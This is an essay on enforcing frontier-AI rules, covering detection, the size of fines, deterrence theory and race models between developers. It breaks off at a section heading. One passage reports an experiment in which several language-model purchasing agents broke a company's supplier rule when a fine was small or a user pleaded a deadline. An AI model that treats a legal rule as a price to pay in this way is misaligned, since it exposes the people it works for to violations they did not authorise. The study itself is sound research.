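# Enforcing rules on transformative AI: developer incentives, actors outside the law, and the risk of a single chance

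## What enforcing AI rules involves

Enforcing an AI rule means checking whether the people who build and use AI systems obey it, stopping or punishing those who do not, and changing the rule if it proves wrong. Governments already do this for aircraft, medicines and banks, through agencies that took decades to build. For the most powerful AI systems, this work began only recently, and a rule can fail in three ways. A company bound by the rule may gain more from breaking it than from obeying it. Someone the rule does not bind, such as a foreign laboratory or a thief with a stolen copy of the system, may cause the harm. Or lawmakers may have drafted the rule badly, and the harm may happen before they can correct the rule.

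The stakes depend on how powerful AI systems become. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines *transformative AI* as AI powerful enough to change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The comparison is meant literally, but Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker behind the definition, later reported that most people who encountered it misunderstood it, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was widespread and sounded similar.

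A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Training uses *compute*, the hardware and processing needed to make and run a model. Lawmakers often use compute to decide whom a rule covers because it can be measured. California's law of September 2025 applies to companies whose models took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a chip) to train, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). A *covered developer* is a developer that is bound by a rule and within its regulator's reach. An *outside actor* is a person, company or state that is not bound by the rule or is beyond the regulator's reach.

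### The enforcement chain

Enforcement requires five things: a rule, a way to observe whether people obey it, a body that acts on the findings, a sanction or a way to stop the activity, and a way to correct the rule.

An invented case shows how they depend on each other. A country bans the release of any model that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. A company called Halden finishes a model in March and plans to sell it in April. The national testing institute tests the model for a week and finds that it gives working instructions. But the institute can only publish its findings, and the ministry that can impose fines needs until autumn to bring a case. Halden releases the model on schedule, making the instructions available despite a clear ban, an accurate test and the threat of a large fine.

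Suppose parliament then lets the institute halt releases but forgets to give it access to models before they go on sale. The institute can't examine a model in time to know whether to halt its release. Or suppose the institute has both the power and the access, but the ban covers only models that produce text, and Halden's next product demonstrates the procedure in video. Even if every official does the job correctly, the country still needs a new rule.

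Writers on regulation divide enforcement into slightly different parts. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, tell policymakers to ask whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the rules, and whether the consequences are enough to deter violations. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades enforceability on similar criteria: monitoring, penalties and binding legal force. Both lists stop at penalties, but Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, also included what a regulator does afterwards. Drawing on work with Britain's environment ministry and its policing of sea fishing, they split enforcement into five tasks: detecting bad behaviour, developing tools to respond to it, using those tools, assessing whether they work, and modifying them. They also warned against treating these tasks as a neat sequence. A regulator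 that prosecutes aggressively may alienate the companies it depends on for information, which makes the next violation harder to detect.

Assessing enforcement is hard because a regulator has to estimate the violations it never sees, which Baldwin and Black call "off the screen" activity. If fishing inspectors catch fewer boats breaking the rules, they may be deterring violations or failing to detect them. Baldwin and Black also ask whether a regime can change its rules fast enough to keep up with new risks. Correcting a fishing quota slowly means losing some fish, but in a fast takeoff, where AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within months or less, the correction might come too late.

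Many existing AI rules leave out a step that enforcement requires. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, reviewed laws, bills, guidelines and strategies in the European Union and nineteen countries, none of them home to a frontier developer. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 56 percent didn't specify who would notice a breach. Those that did specify a form of detection most often relied on the regulated party to monitor itself. Absolute bans did worst, with 27 of 39 including no means of detection.

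The later steps in enforcement looked no better. Of 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, 19 set no consequence for failing to report. South Korea's guidelines for financial companies specify who must receive a report and what triggers one, but set no penalty and no deadline, so, as Schwab and colleagues point out, no report can be late. Eleven of the jurisdictions had a body to evaluate AI models, but only the EU's could act on what it found. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the most active testers in the sample, resembles the institute in the Halden story: it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

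Some of this is less damning than it looks, because only 22 percent of the mapped provisions are in binding law, and a strategy paper would not normally carry a fine. The counts also cover only written provisions, and practice can be stricter. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". But such informal pressure works on companies that want to stay on good terms with the ministry, and the harder cases are those that don't.

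### Who has to obey, and what can reach them

Developers are easiest to police when the rules cover them and they have no good alternative to staying in the territory. Their offices, staff, customers and bank accounts are there, so the ordinary tools of inspections, fines, licences and court orders all work on them. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a domestic regulator as having direct legal authority over those inside its borders and none over anyone outside. Curl and Rozenshtein also note that a concentrated industry is easier to regulate, since there are fewer companies to watch and each has more reputation to lose.

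Other covered developers could move away. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes oversight by contract, concedes that a laboratory facing a stop on years of work can withdraw, restructure or shift the work to another jurisdiction. Its plan would have investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business, since a laboratory needs them wherever it goes. By the paper's own estimate, this would work for willing laboratories, but a statute would be needed to bind the rest. A statute is also limited by borders. After a developer leaves, the government still controls its own market and can refuse entry to the product. Most countries are in this position from the start. The states in the study by Schwab and colleagues must govern models built abroad by companies they can neither license nor tax.

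Developers that are below the legal thresholds or in hiding pose a different problem, because the regulator may not know that they matter or even that they exist. How many models the law covers depends heavily on where lawmakers set the threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a May 2026 tally by the research group Epoch AI. The tally had three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen more between that and 10²⁵, where the EU's heaviest duties begin. The three did not include Anthropic's Mythos, whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities had alarmed the White House a month earlier, so the tally probably reflects what outsiders can estimate more than what exists.

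For a small developer that the authorities know about, the remedy is fairly simple. The EU's AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. California considered and dropped a weaker version, which would have required the attorney general to go back to the legislature first. For a developer in hiding, the regulator has to target the resources the developer cannot do without, which at present are advanced chips and the data centres that house them. Curl and Rozenshtein see these chokepoints as valuable precisely when no court can reach a defendant. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that customers can switch to cloud providers in less regulated countries, and that controls on cloud services do not cover hardware that a developer owns and runs itself.

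Gaps in enforcement are likely to widen. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect the compute needed for dangerous capabilities to fall over time, which would enable more and more people to break the rules. For each control, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the level of compute at which it stops working. They divide the task into keeping uncontrolled actors from acquiring resources, finding capacity that is already outside control, and keeping actors already under control from escaping it. Existing proposals concentrate on the third task, so most of the design effort has gone into developers that regulators can already see.

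The last group is states, which can build dangerous systems of their own or shelter developers that leave other countries. No regulator can fine a state or revoke its licence, so the remaining tools are agreements backed by verification, export restrictions, and threats. *Beyond Training* contrasts a domestic regulator, whose advantage is direct enforcement, with a body coordinating several countries, whose advantage is checking what each of them does.

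Developers can move in or out of the group that the rules cover. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where newcomers can enter the industry cheaply, rules that bind only established companies may shift the activity to less scrupulous ones. A regulator that tightens control over covered developers therefore also has to monitor outside actors.

### Acting before harm or after it

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguished three stages at which the law can intervene. It can prevent an act, as when a town fences its reservoir to keep people from polluting the water. It can punish an act whether or not harm follows, as when a hotel without sprinklers pays a fine even if it never has a fire. Or it can make whoever caused harm pay for it afterwards, as accident law does. The matching tools for AI are a licence that a developer needs before release, a fine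 for skipping a required safety test, and a lawsuit by the victims.

The best time to intervene depends largely on who knows more and on whether threats of punishment work. Shavell finds an advantage in waiting until harm occurs when the state understands a danger less well than the people creating it, because the harm is evidence of how dangerous the act was. When culprits are hard to catch or too poor to pay, threats deter less and prevention looks better. For example, someone who pollutes a reservoir is hard to identify, so it makes sense to put up a fence, which is cheap.

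He gives an example in which an act gains a person 50 but has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, twice the gain, so the act should not happen. If the law imposes a penalty only after harm occurs, the person faces a 10 percent chance of losing at most everything they own, which is enough to deter them only if they own at least 500. A certain fine of 100 for the act itself deters anyone who owns at least 50. Penalizing the act can therefore deter people who could not pay for the damage.

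Developers of frontier AI know their models better than any ministry does, which favours waiting until harm occurs and then compensating victims. But the worst harms could exceed any company's assets, and Curl and Rozenshtein judge prevention more valuable where harm is irreversible or too fast for a remedy to matter. Prevention requires officials to predict the dangers of a technology with countless uses, and they may ban too much. Developers and their customers pay for prevention, while if the law applies only after harm, the victims pay first and then try to recover the money. Waiting and compensating is a reasonable policy for a biased hiring tool but a poor one for a pandemic.

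Schwab and colleagues map 127 existing prohibitions on AI, of which 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. An inspector can test for a capability before release, but nobody can catch a forbidden use until someone attempts it, so most of these prohibitions can't be enforced in advance.

### The 2023 proposal

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by 24 people from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, set out an early and detailed plan for acting sooner. It describes three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear without the developer noticing, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and models spread quickly through open release, imitation and theft. The first weakens the argument for leaving matters to whoever knows most, because sometimes nobody knows that a model has a dangerous capability.

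Their plan had three parts: standards for safe development, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing (mandatory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers), and mechanisms to secure compliance. They described compliance mechanisms of increasing strictness. Companies could certify themselves, which the group thought insufficient. A supervisory authority could name violators publicly, fine them or shut them out of the market. The strictest option was for the government to require a licence to release a frontier model, as it does for medicines, and perhaps another to develop one, as the United States does for experimental aircraft. The argument for licensing development was that thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally before selling them.

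Anderljung and colleagues reserved licences for the highest-risk activities and thought them potentially excessive for the systems of 2023. They warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, that regulators who lack expertise could fall under the industry's influence, and that regulation can entrench leading companies. They called criminals and adversary governments "unregulable" but only partly acknowledged the gap this leaves. Each of their compliance tools works only if a regulator can find the developer, so protection against everyone else depends on how well the developers under regulation guard their models.

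Since 2023, the EU and several American states have written into law many of the measures that let regulators see what AI developers are doing, but the strongest powers have had less success. CSIS records that California's governor vetoed a bill that included a shutdown requirement, and that before New York's bill became law, legislators removed a duty to withhold high-risk models.

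## How large and how certain a penalty must be

Because the new laws mostly lack licences and shutdown powers, a developer tempted to break a rule has little to fear except a fine. Economists have a simple test for whether a fine is large enough. By that test, some fines are too small by a factor of a thousand, and the test does not work in a few cases that matter a great deal for AI.

### The deterrence condition

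*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, criminals have the same motives as everyone else but face different gains and losses. Becker wrote the value of an offence as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the gain, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U measures how much the offender values a given sum.

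A company that cares only about its average profit values every dollar equally, so U drops out. Call the gain from the violation G and the fine F. The company gains G whether or not anyone catches it, and it pays F with probability p, so the violation is worth G − pF on average. If obeying earns nothing extra, the company obeys when

pF > G.

The left side is the *expected penalty*, the size of the sanction multiplied by the probability that the violator suffers it. G is everything the company gains from the violation, such as money saved on safety work and sales made while competitors are still testing.

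Regulators also make mistakes. Let q be the probability that they fine a company that obeyed. Obeying now costs qF on average, so the company obeys only when −qF is greater than G − pF, which rearranges to

(p − q)F > G.

A penalty deters violations only to the extent that p, the chance of punishing a violator, exceeds q, the chance of punishing a developer who complied. Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) makes the same point, arguing that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it reduces the advantage of staying innocent. Suppose a regulator starts to accept weaker evidence, which raises p from 0.5 to 0.7 but also raises q from 0.05 to 0.3. The regulator catches more violators, but deterrence weakens because the gap falls from 0.45 to 0.4. Wrongful penalties seem likely in AI, where competent testers can disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

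### An illustrative case

Suppose Halden, the invented company from the nerve-agent example, has an annual turnover of $40 billion. By skipping a required safety test, it can release its next model a few months early and earn an extra $1 billion. The table shows how likely punishment must be for obeying to be more profitable, under three ceilings on the fine.

| Ceiling on the fine | Largest possible fine | p must exceed (no mistaken fines) | p must exceed (regulator fines 1 in 10 honest companies) |
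|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | impossible | impossible |
| 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 10% of turnover | $4 billion | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Under California's ceiling of $1 million per violation, Halden profits even if the state catches it every time. It would have to commit a thousand separately punishable violations before the fines matched its gain. At 3 percent, the ceiling in the EU's rules for general-purpose models, enforcement has to be close to perfect, even if the regulator imposes the maximum fine. If the regulator usually imposes half the maximum, the 3 percent ceiling yields $600 million and can't deter Halden, while the 10 percent ceiling deters it only if p is above 0.5.

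Halden's turnover is realistic for a leading developer. Fortune (December 2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion. At that size, the 3 percent ceiling would need p above 0.67 and the 10 percent ceiling would need p above 0.2. The ceiling in dollars also depends on how revenue is counted. Axios (October 2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, said that a widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does with its own revenue. Counted that way, 3 percent of OpenAI's revenue is $2.1 billion instead of $1.5 billion.

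The $1 billion gain is the least certain number in the example. Halden can estimate what a few months' lead is worth, but it has no reason to help the regulator, which has to guess.

If only the product pF matters, a government can save money by catching fewer violators and fining them more. Halving p and doubling F leaves the expected penalty unchanged but requires fewer inspectors. Becker concluded that when offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy sets p close to zero and makes the punishment enormous. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but punished them harshly. But he noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, which pushes p down further. Fines on companies have a harder limit, because a company can't pay more than it has.

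The trade-off between p and F also depends on how offenders feel about risk. A 10 percent chance of a $4 billion fine and a 40 percent chance of a $1 billion fine both cost $400 million on average. A cautious company fears the $4 billion fine more, since a loss that size might bankrupt it. A company whose founders expect either to dominate the industry or to disappear may see little difference between losing $1 billion and losing $4 billion, so the 40 percent chance worries them more. Becker showed more generally that people who like risk respond more to a higher p than to an equal percentage increase in the punishment, and that cautious people do the reverse. If the founders of AI companies are unusually fond of risk, which is at least plausible, huge but rare fines will deter them less than smaller, more likely fines with the same average cost.

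### Certainty and severity

Nagin's chapter *Deterrence*, which restates his 2013 review of research on ordinary crime, likewise concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) condensed the same review into advice for American lawmakers.

The evidence against severity comes mostly from prison sentences. In Florida, offenders move from juvenile to adult courts at 18 and face much harsher punishment, yet two economists found almost no drop in offending at that age. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no visible effect. California's "three strikes" law had more effect. Among people with two serious convictions, who faced 25 years or more for a third, arrests were about 20 percent lower than in a comparable group, although the cost of imprisonment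 probably far exceeded the benefit.

The evidence for certainty comes mostly from policing. In a randomized experiment in Minneapolis, doubling patrols at the places with the most crime cut calls about crime by 6 to 13 percent. Crime near the National Mall in Washington fell during terrorism alerts, when the police sent more officers there. Nagin attributes part of the difference to informal penalties, since people who are arrested can lose standing with family, friends and employers, whatever a court later decides.

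It is unclear how much of this applies to companies. Nagin describes a natural experiment from September 1944, when the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected, presumably because fraudsters had never worried much about police on the street. A developer that skips a safety test is more like a fraudster than a robber. More inspectors will change its behaviour only if they can see what happens inside the company.

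The findings on severity may carry over even less well. They concern making long prison sentences longer, and Nagin interprets them as showing diminishing returns, where lengthening a short sentence deters but lengthening a long one adds little. AI fines can be more like short sentences. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, a $1 million fine is equivalent to a fine of $1.25 for someone who earns $50,000 a year. The research on prison sentences gives no reason to think that raising such a fine a thousandfold would be pointless.

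Direct evidence on what deters companies is thin. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 106 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. New or stricter laws had a small effect on companies. Regulatory policies such as inspections had a modest, consistent effect on individuals but mixed effects on companies, and combining several measures had a small, consistent effect on both. Results for punitive sanctions, which include fines and the likelihood of prosecution, conflicted too much to support a conclusion. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), by largely the same team, pooled results from 58 studies. Among measures used alone, it found a significant effect on companies only for regulatory policy, and that effect varied with the type of study.

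No one has rigorously tested whether the certainty of a penalty deters companies more than its severity, or even whether fines deter them at all. The studies that found no effect used data too poor to rule one out. Simpson and colleagues rated the evidence low in quality and suspected that older studies found effects more often because their designs were weaker.

Curl and Rozenshtein nevertheless apply the certainty finding to AI. They suggest that governments may gain more from investing in monitoring and detection than from raising penalties, and that publicizing an enforcement action may matter more than its effect on the company involved. This advice is reasonable once F is well above G. Below that point, the legislature has to raise the maximum fine before paying for more inspectors, because no amount of detection makes a $1 million fine deter Halden.

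Detection is also only part of p. Nagin breaks the certainty of punishment into the successive probabilities that the authorities catch the offender, prosecute, win a conviction and impose a sanction. Suppose that for Halden these are 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplied together, they give a p of 0.18, which is too low to deter Halden even with a ceiling of 10 percent. Without adding inspectors, raising the chance of prosecution from 0.5 to 0.75 would bring p to 0.27, enough to deter Halden at the same ceiling.

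### Small violations and large ones

A developer chooses how badly to break the rules as well as whether to break them. Stigler's essay, from 1970, gives the example of a country that cuts off a thief's hand for stealing five dollars. The thief may as well take $5,000. What is missing is *marginal deterrence*, the extra penalty for committing a worse offence. If a small violation earns G₁ and a large one G₂, an offender has no reason to trade up as long as

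p₂F₂ − p₁F₁ > G₂ − G₁,

so the extra expected penalty has to exceed the extra gain.

Suppose Halden can save $50 million by running a cut-down version of the required test, or earn $1 billion by skipping the test. For either violation, the law allows a $1.2 billion fine and the probability of punishment is 0.5. The expected penalty of $600 million is more than the cut-down test would save but less than Halden would earn by skipping the test, so Halden will skip it.

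A ceiling on penalties can also fail to deter later violations. Once Halden expects to pay the maximum, it faces no further penalty for breaking the same rule again or lying about what it did. The problem is worst for rules that require companies to report accidents. If the penalty for hiding a security breach is no larger than the penalty for having one, it gives a company that has already suffered a breach no reason to report it. To prevent this, the law has to keep penalties for ordinary violations below the ceiling and punish concealment more heavily than whatever was concealed.

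Stigler expected authorities to restore some of the balance on their own, because they pursue large crimes harder and so raise the probability of conviction, p, along with the stakes. But he also noticed that criminals have a reason to offend rarely and for large sums. If p is the same for each offence, the probability of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1, someone who offends ten times has a 65 percent chance of at least one conviction, and after each arrest the police know more about that person's habits. A developer that cuts corners every month will probably come to its regulator's attention, but it has a much better chance of escaping if it behaves well for years and breaks a single rule at the most valuable moment.

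### When a fine becomes a price

Marginal deterrence is a reason to keep penalties for minor violations low, but a very low fine can be worse than none. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the child. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. Then six centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more, while the other four changed nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

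The six centres averaged 8 late pickups a week before the fine, about 16 while it was in force, and nearly 19 in the four weeks after it ended. Over the same period, the average at the four comparison centres fell from 10 to about 8.

Detection was certain here, so p was 1, but the 10-shekel fine was too small to deter parents, given that a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels per hour. It's harder to explain why parents were more punctual when there was no fine. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that the contract with parents didn't cover lateness, so parents could imagine that something worse would happen if they were late too often, such as the centre expelling their child. Parents learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, and they remembered this after the fine was removed. If that explanation is right, the result fits Becker's condition, because the fine lowered the penalty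 that parents expected.

A low legal cap on penalties could have the same effect on an AI developer that had feared something vaguer and worse, such as a ban on its product. But a company with a legal department may not think like a parent running late. Gneezy and Rustichini also didn't expect every fine to backfire, and supposed that no parent would come late if the fine were very large.

An experiment on AI systems found a similar reversal. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as purchasing assistants at an invented company. The instructions told each model to watch costs and stated a rule that the company had to use suppliers with a certain environmental certificate for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier without the certificate charged $2,800 and the cheapest with it charged $5,200, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

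Some versions of the instructions described the penalty. One said an audit was "unlikely but possible" and set the fine at $2,400, while another said an audit was "likely" and set the fine at $7,200. The researchers treated "unlikely" as a 20 percent chance and "likely" as 80 percent, which gives expected penalties of $480 and $5,760. An agent that only compared the expected penalty with the gain from breaking the rule would break it in the first case and obey it in the second.

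When the instructions stated the rule as a firm requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time. Five of those ten still did so with the small fine. Compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 34 percent with the small fine, but returned to 100 percent with the large one. Compliance by Gemma 4, also from Google, fell to 48 percent with the small fine. More models were sensitive to the fine when the instructions used a softer wording that only mentioned that the regulation existed. With that wording, the small fine cut compliance by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 from 93 to 40 percent.

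News about other companies also had large effects. Under the softer wording and the small fine, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 percent of the time, but 92 percent when the instructions mentioned that another company had paid a fine. This agrees with what Curl and Rozenshtein suggest about publicity, at least for software. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was statistically significant for only two models. Time pressure lowered compliance the most. When a user pleaded a deadline under the softer wording and the small fine, every model complied 9 percent of the time or less.

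Okamoto and colleagues ran each condition 25 times, so a single percentage could easily be off by ten points, though a fall from 100 to 34 is too large to be noise. A bigger limitation is that the fine and the chance of an audit rose together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of severity from that of certainty. The models that obeyed less often may have been reacting to the word "unlikely" more than to the $2,400. The experiment also tested chatbots ordering toner cartridges, which doesn't show how a board of directors decides on a release. The results matter more directly for companies that hand routine decisions to AI agents, since their choice of model partly determines whether they obey a legal rule or treat the fine as a business cost.

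Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of the fine out of the instructions given to models like Gemini. A company can do that with its own software, but a legislature has to publish its penalties, so they need to be large enough to deter someone who weighs the expected penalty against the gain from breaking the rule.

### Very large gains and managers who do not pay

The people who run frontier developers may expect to gain much more from transformative AI than Halden's $1 billion. Suppose Halden's directors believe that the first company to build it will gain $2 trillion, and that breaking a rule raises Halden's chance of being first by five percentage points. G is then $100 billion. Even if Halden were certain to pay it, a fine of 10 percent of turnover would equal only a twenty-fifth of that. To deter the directors, the fine would have to exceed two and a half years of turnover,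 which Halden probably couldn't pay if it lost the race.

Delay weakens fines further. Nagin observes that postponing a fine always helps the person who owes it, whereas some people would rather get other punishments over with. If Halden's investors expect a return of 15 percent a year, a $4 billion fine that arrives after five years in court is equivalent to paying about $2 billion today. In the original example, the probability needed to deter Halden would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. Directors who expect a fast takeoff may also think the race will be over long before any court rules.

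Money may not be their only motive either. Directors convinced that a more reckless competitor will win if they hold back could see the violation as a duty, and then G cannot be expressed in money. One response is to take away the gain instead of raising the fine. An order to withdraw the model removes the head start gained from the violation, which is part of the case for blocking power.

Becker's condition also treats a company as one person, but in practice managers decide and shareholders pay. This makes no difference for a director whose only stake in the decision is 1 percent of Halden's shares, because she bears 1 percent of the fine and receives 1 percent of the gain. But a manager who owns no shares and receives a $20 million bonus for releasing the model on time loses nothing if the fine arrives three years after she has left. Share options distort the decision in a similar way,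 because their value can rise without limit but can't fall below zero.

Sanctions on individuals are the usual answer to both problems. A court can disqualify people from running a company or send them to prison, and shareholders can't bear either penalty for them, though they can reimburse a personal fine unless the law forbids it. Prison also deters people whose gains are too large for any fine to match, since even someone who has made $10 billion can't recover two years spent in prison. Becker noted that a given prison term generally costs high earners more, because they lose more income. But he also pointed out that society bears much of the cost of prison, such as guards and buildings, whereas a fine only transfers money. Disqualification is cheaper for the state than prison and suits the offence better, since it removes the power that the person misused.

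The deterrence condition applies to managers as it does to companies. If a manager would gain a $20 million bonus by breaking the rule and has a 10 percent chance of being convicted, she obeys if she would give up more than $200 million to avoid the sentence. Few people could say how much they would give up. If the chance of conviction is 50 percent, the threshold falls to $40 million, and it becomes much easier to believe that the risk of prison or the end of her career would outweigh the bonus.

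Some of the best evidence that short but likely sentences work comes from a randomized trial on overdue court fines. Nagin reports that the imminent threat of jail was a powerful incentive to pay, even when the jail term was short, a result the researchers called "the miracle of the cells". He concludes that a punishment must be unpleasant but need not be draconian. Executives are not much like people with unpaid court fines, and Simpson and colleagues found too little data to judge whether laws against corporate crime deter individuals. On this evidence, a government that wants to deter executives should prefer a two-year ban it can impose often to a twenty-year sentence it will almost never impose.

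A regulator may only have to show that nobody ran a required test to fine a company, but a prosecutor who wants to imprison a manager will usually have to show what that manager knew, in an organization where dozens of people had a hand in the release. Managers are therefore probably less likely to be punished than companies, and they can lower their risk further by not asking questions or by keeping the answers out of writing. Doing so would also deprive the regulator of evidence against the company.

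Mistakes also do more harm here. If prosecutors charge whoever signed the safety report, careful people will refuse to sign, and the job will go to someone less careful. Marginal deterrence is also a concern, because a manager who already faces prison for a skipped test has a strong reason to hide the results of the next one unless coming forward shortens the sentence.

Personal sanctions also work only if authorities can enforce them against the person. An executive disqualified in one country may find work in another. Prison deters only people who expect courts to still have power over them at trial, but an executive who expects a fast takeoff may doubt that courts will.

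## Why developers stay inside a regime or leave it

The $1 billion that Halden could gain by skipping a safety test depends partly on its competitors. Skipping the test puts Halden months ahead if they all run it, but only keeps Halden from falling months behind if they all skip it. Halden can also avoid a fine without obeying the rule, by leaving the regulator's territory or persuading legislators to change the rule.

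### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal model of this rivalry. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The "enmity" e runs from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

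Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth se, so the cut gains the team εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

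s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if µ is at least en. A large µ means that skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
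|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding more teams usually does. Knowing how far along rivals are also raises it, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front, while a team without this knowledge can't tell whether the race is close.

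The model has no regulator, but it is easy to add one. Suppose each team expects a penalty of t for each unit of safety it gives up, whether or not it wins. The safety level becomes µ(1/n + t)/e. With µ and e at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, two teams take full precautions if t is at least 0.5, but five teams do so only if t is at least 0.8. With five teams, the expected penalty must therefore equal at least four-fifths of the prize, and no fine could be that large if the prize is transformative AI.

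A sanction that removes the gain can work even when the odds of being caught are lower. In *To regulate or not* (2019), companies share a market in proportion to their speed, and an unsafe company that the authorities catch earns nothing in that round. If one company cuts corners to move 50 percent faster than four careful ones, its share rises from 20 to 27 percent. Leaving aside what it saves on safety, the company then earns less than it would by being careful once the chance of being caught exceeds 27 percent. This calculation counts only sales along the way and leaves out any prize for finishing first.

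The 2013 model partly fits the AI industry of 2026. Precautions do slow developers down. Companies can study each other's public AI models but not the ones still in the laboratory, so their knowledge falls somewhere between the last two columns of the table. The single finish line fits less well, since several companies sell competing AI models and a company in second place still earns money. Unlike developers in the 2013 model, real ones can change their precautions when a rival does, and can cause a disaster even when they are behind. A fast takeoff would make the finish line more realistic, because a lead of a few weeks might then be decisive.

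*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a competition without a finish line. Two companies each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at which to advance their capability, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the leading company is ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

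Whether companies race or "pace", meaning advance only as fast as safety research, depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how dangerous racing is. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of what happens is not. Between these cutoffs, either can last. In one example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9. Both companies would be better off if both paced, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. In this middle range, a regulator mainly has to convince each company that the other will slow down too.

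Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities, because a company that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. This differs from the earlier result that knowledge is dangerous because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use knowledge only to judge how close the race is. Companies that can respond to each other can also deter each other. AI companies release models several times a year, so it is more realistic to assume that they can respond to each other, and this assumption favours rules that require disclosure.

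Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to rivals more than to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, and neither did participants' general attitude to risk. But an unsafe move by the opponent raised a participant's odds of making an unsafe move in the next round by 80 to 90 percent.

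The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker, since race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns only after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt others too.

### The joining condition

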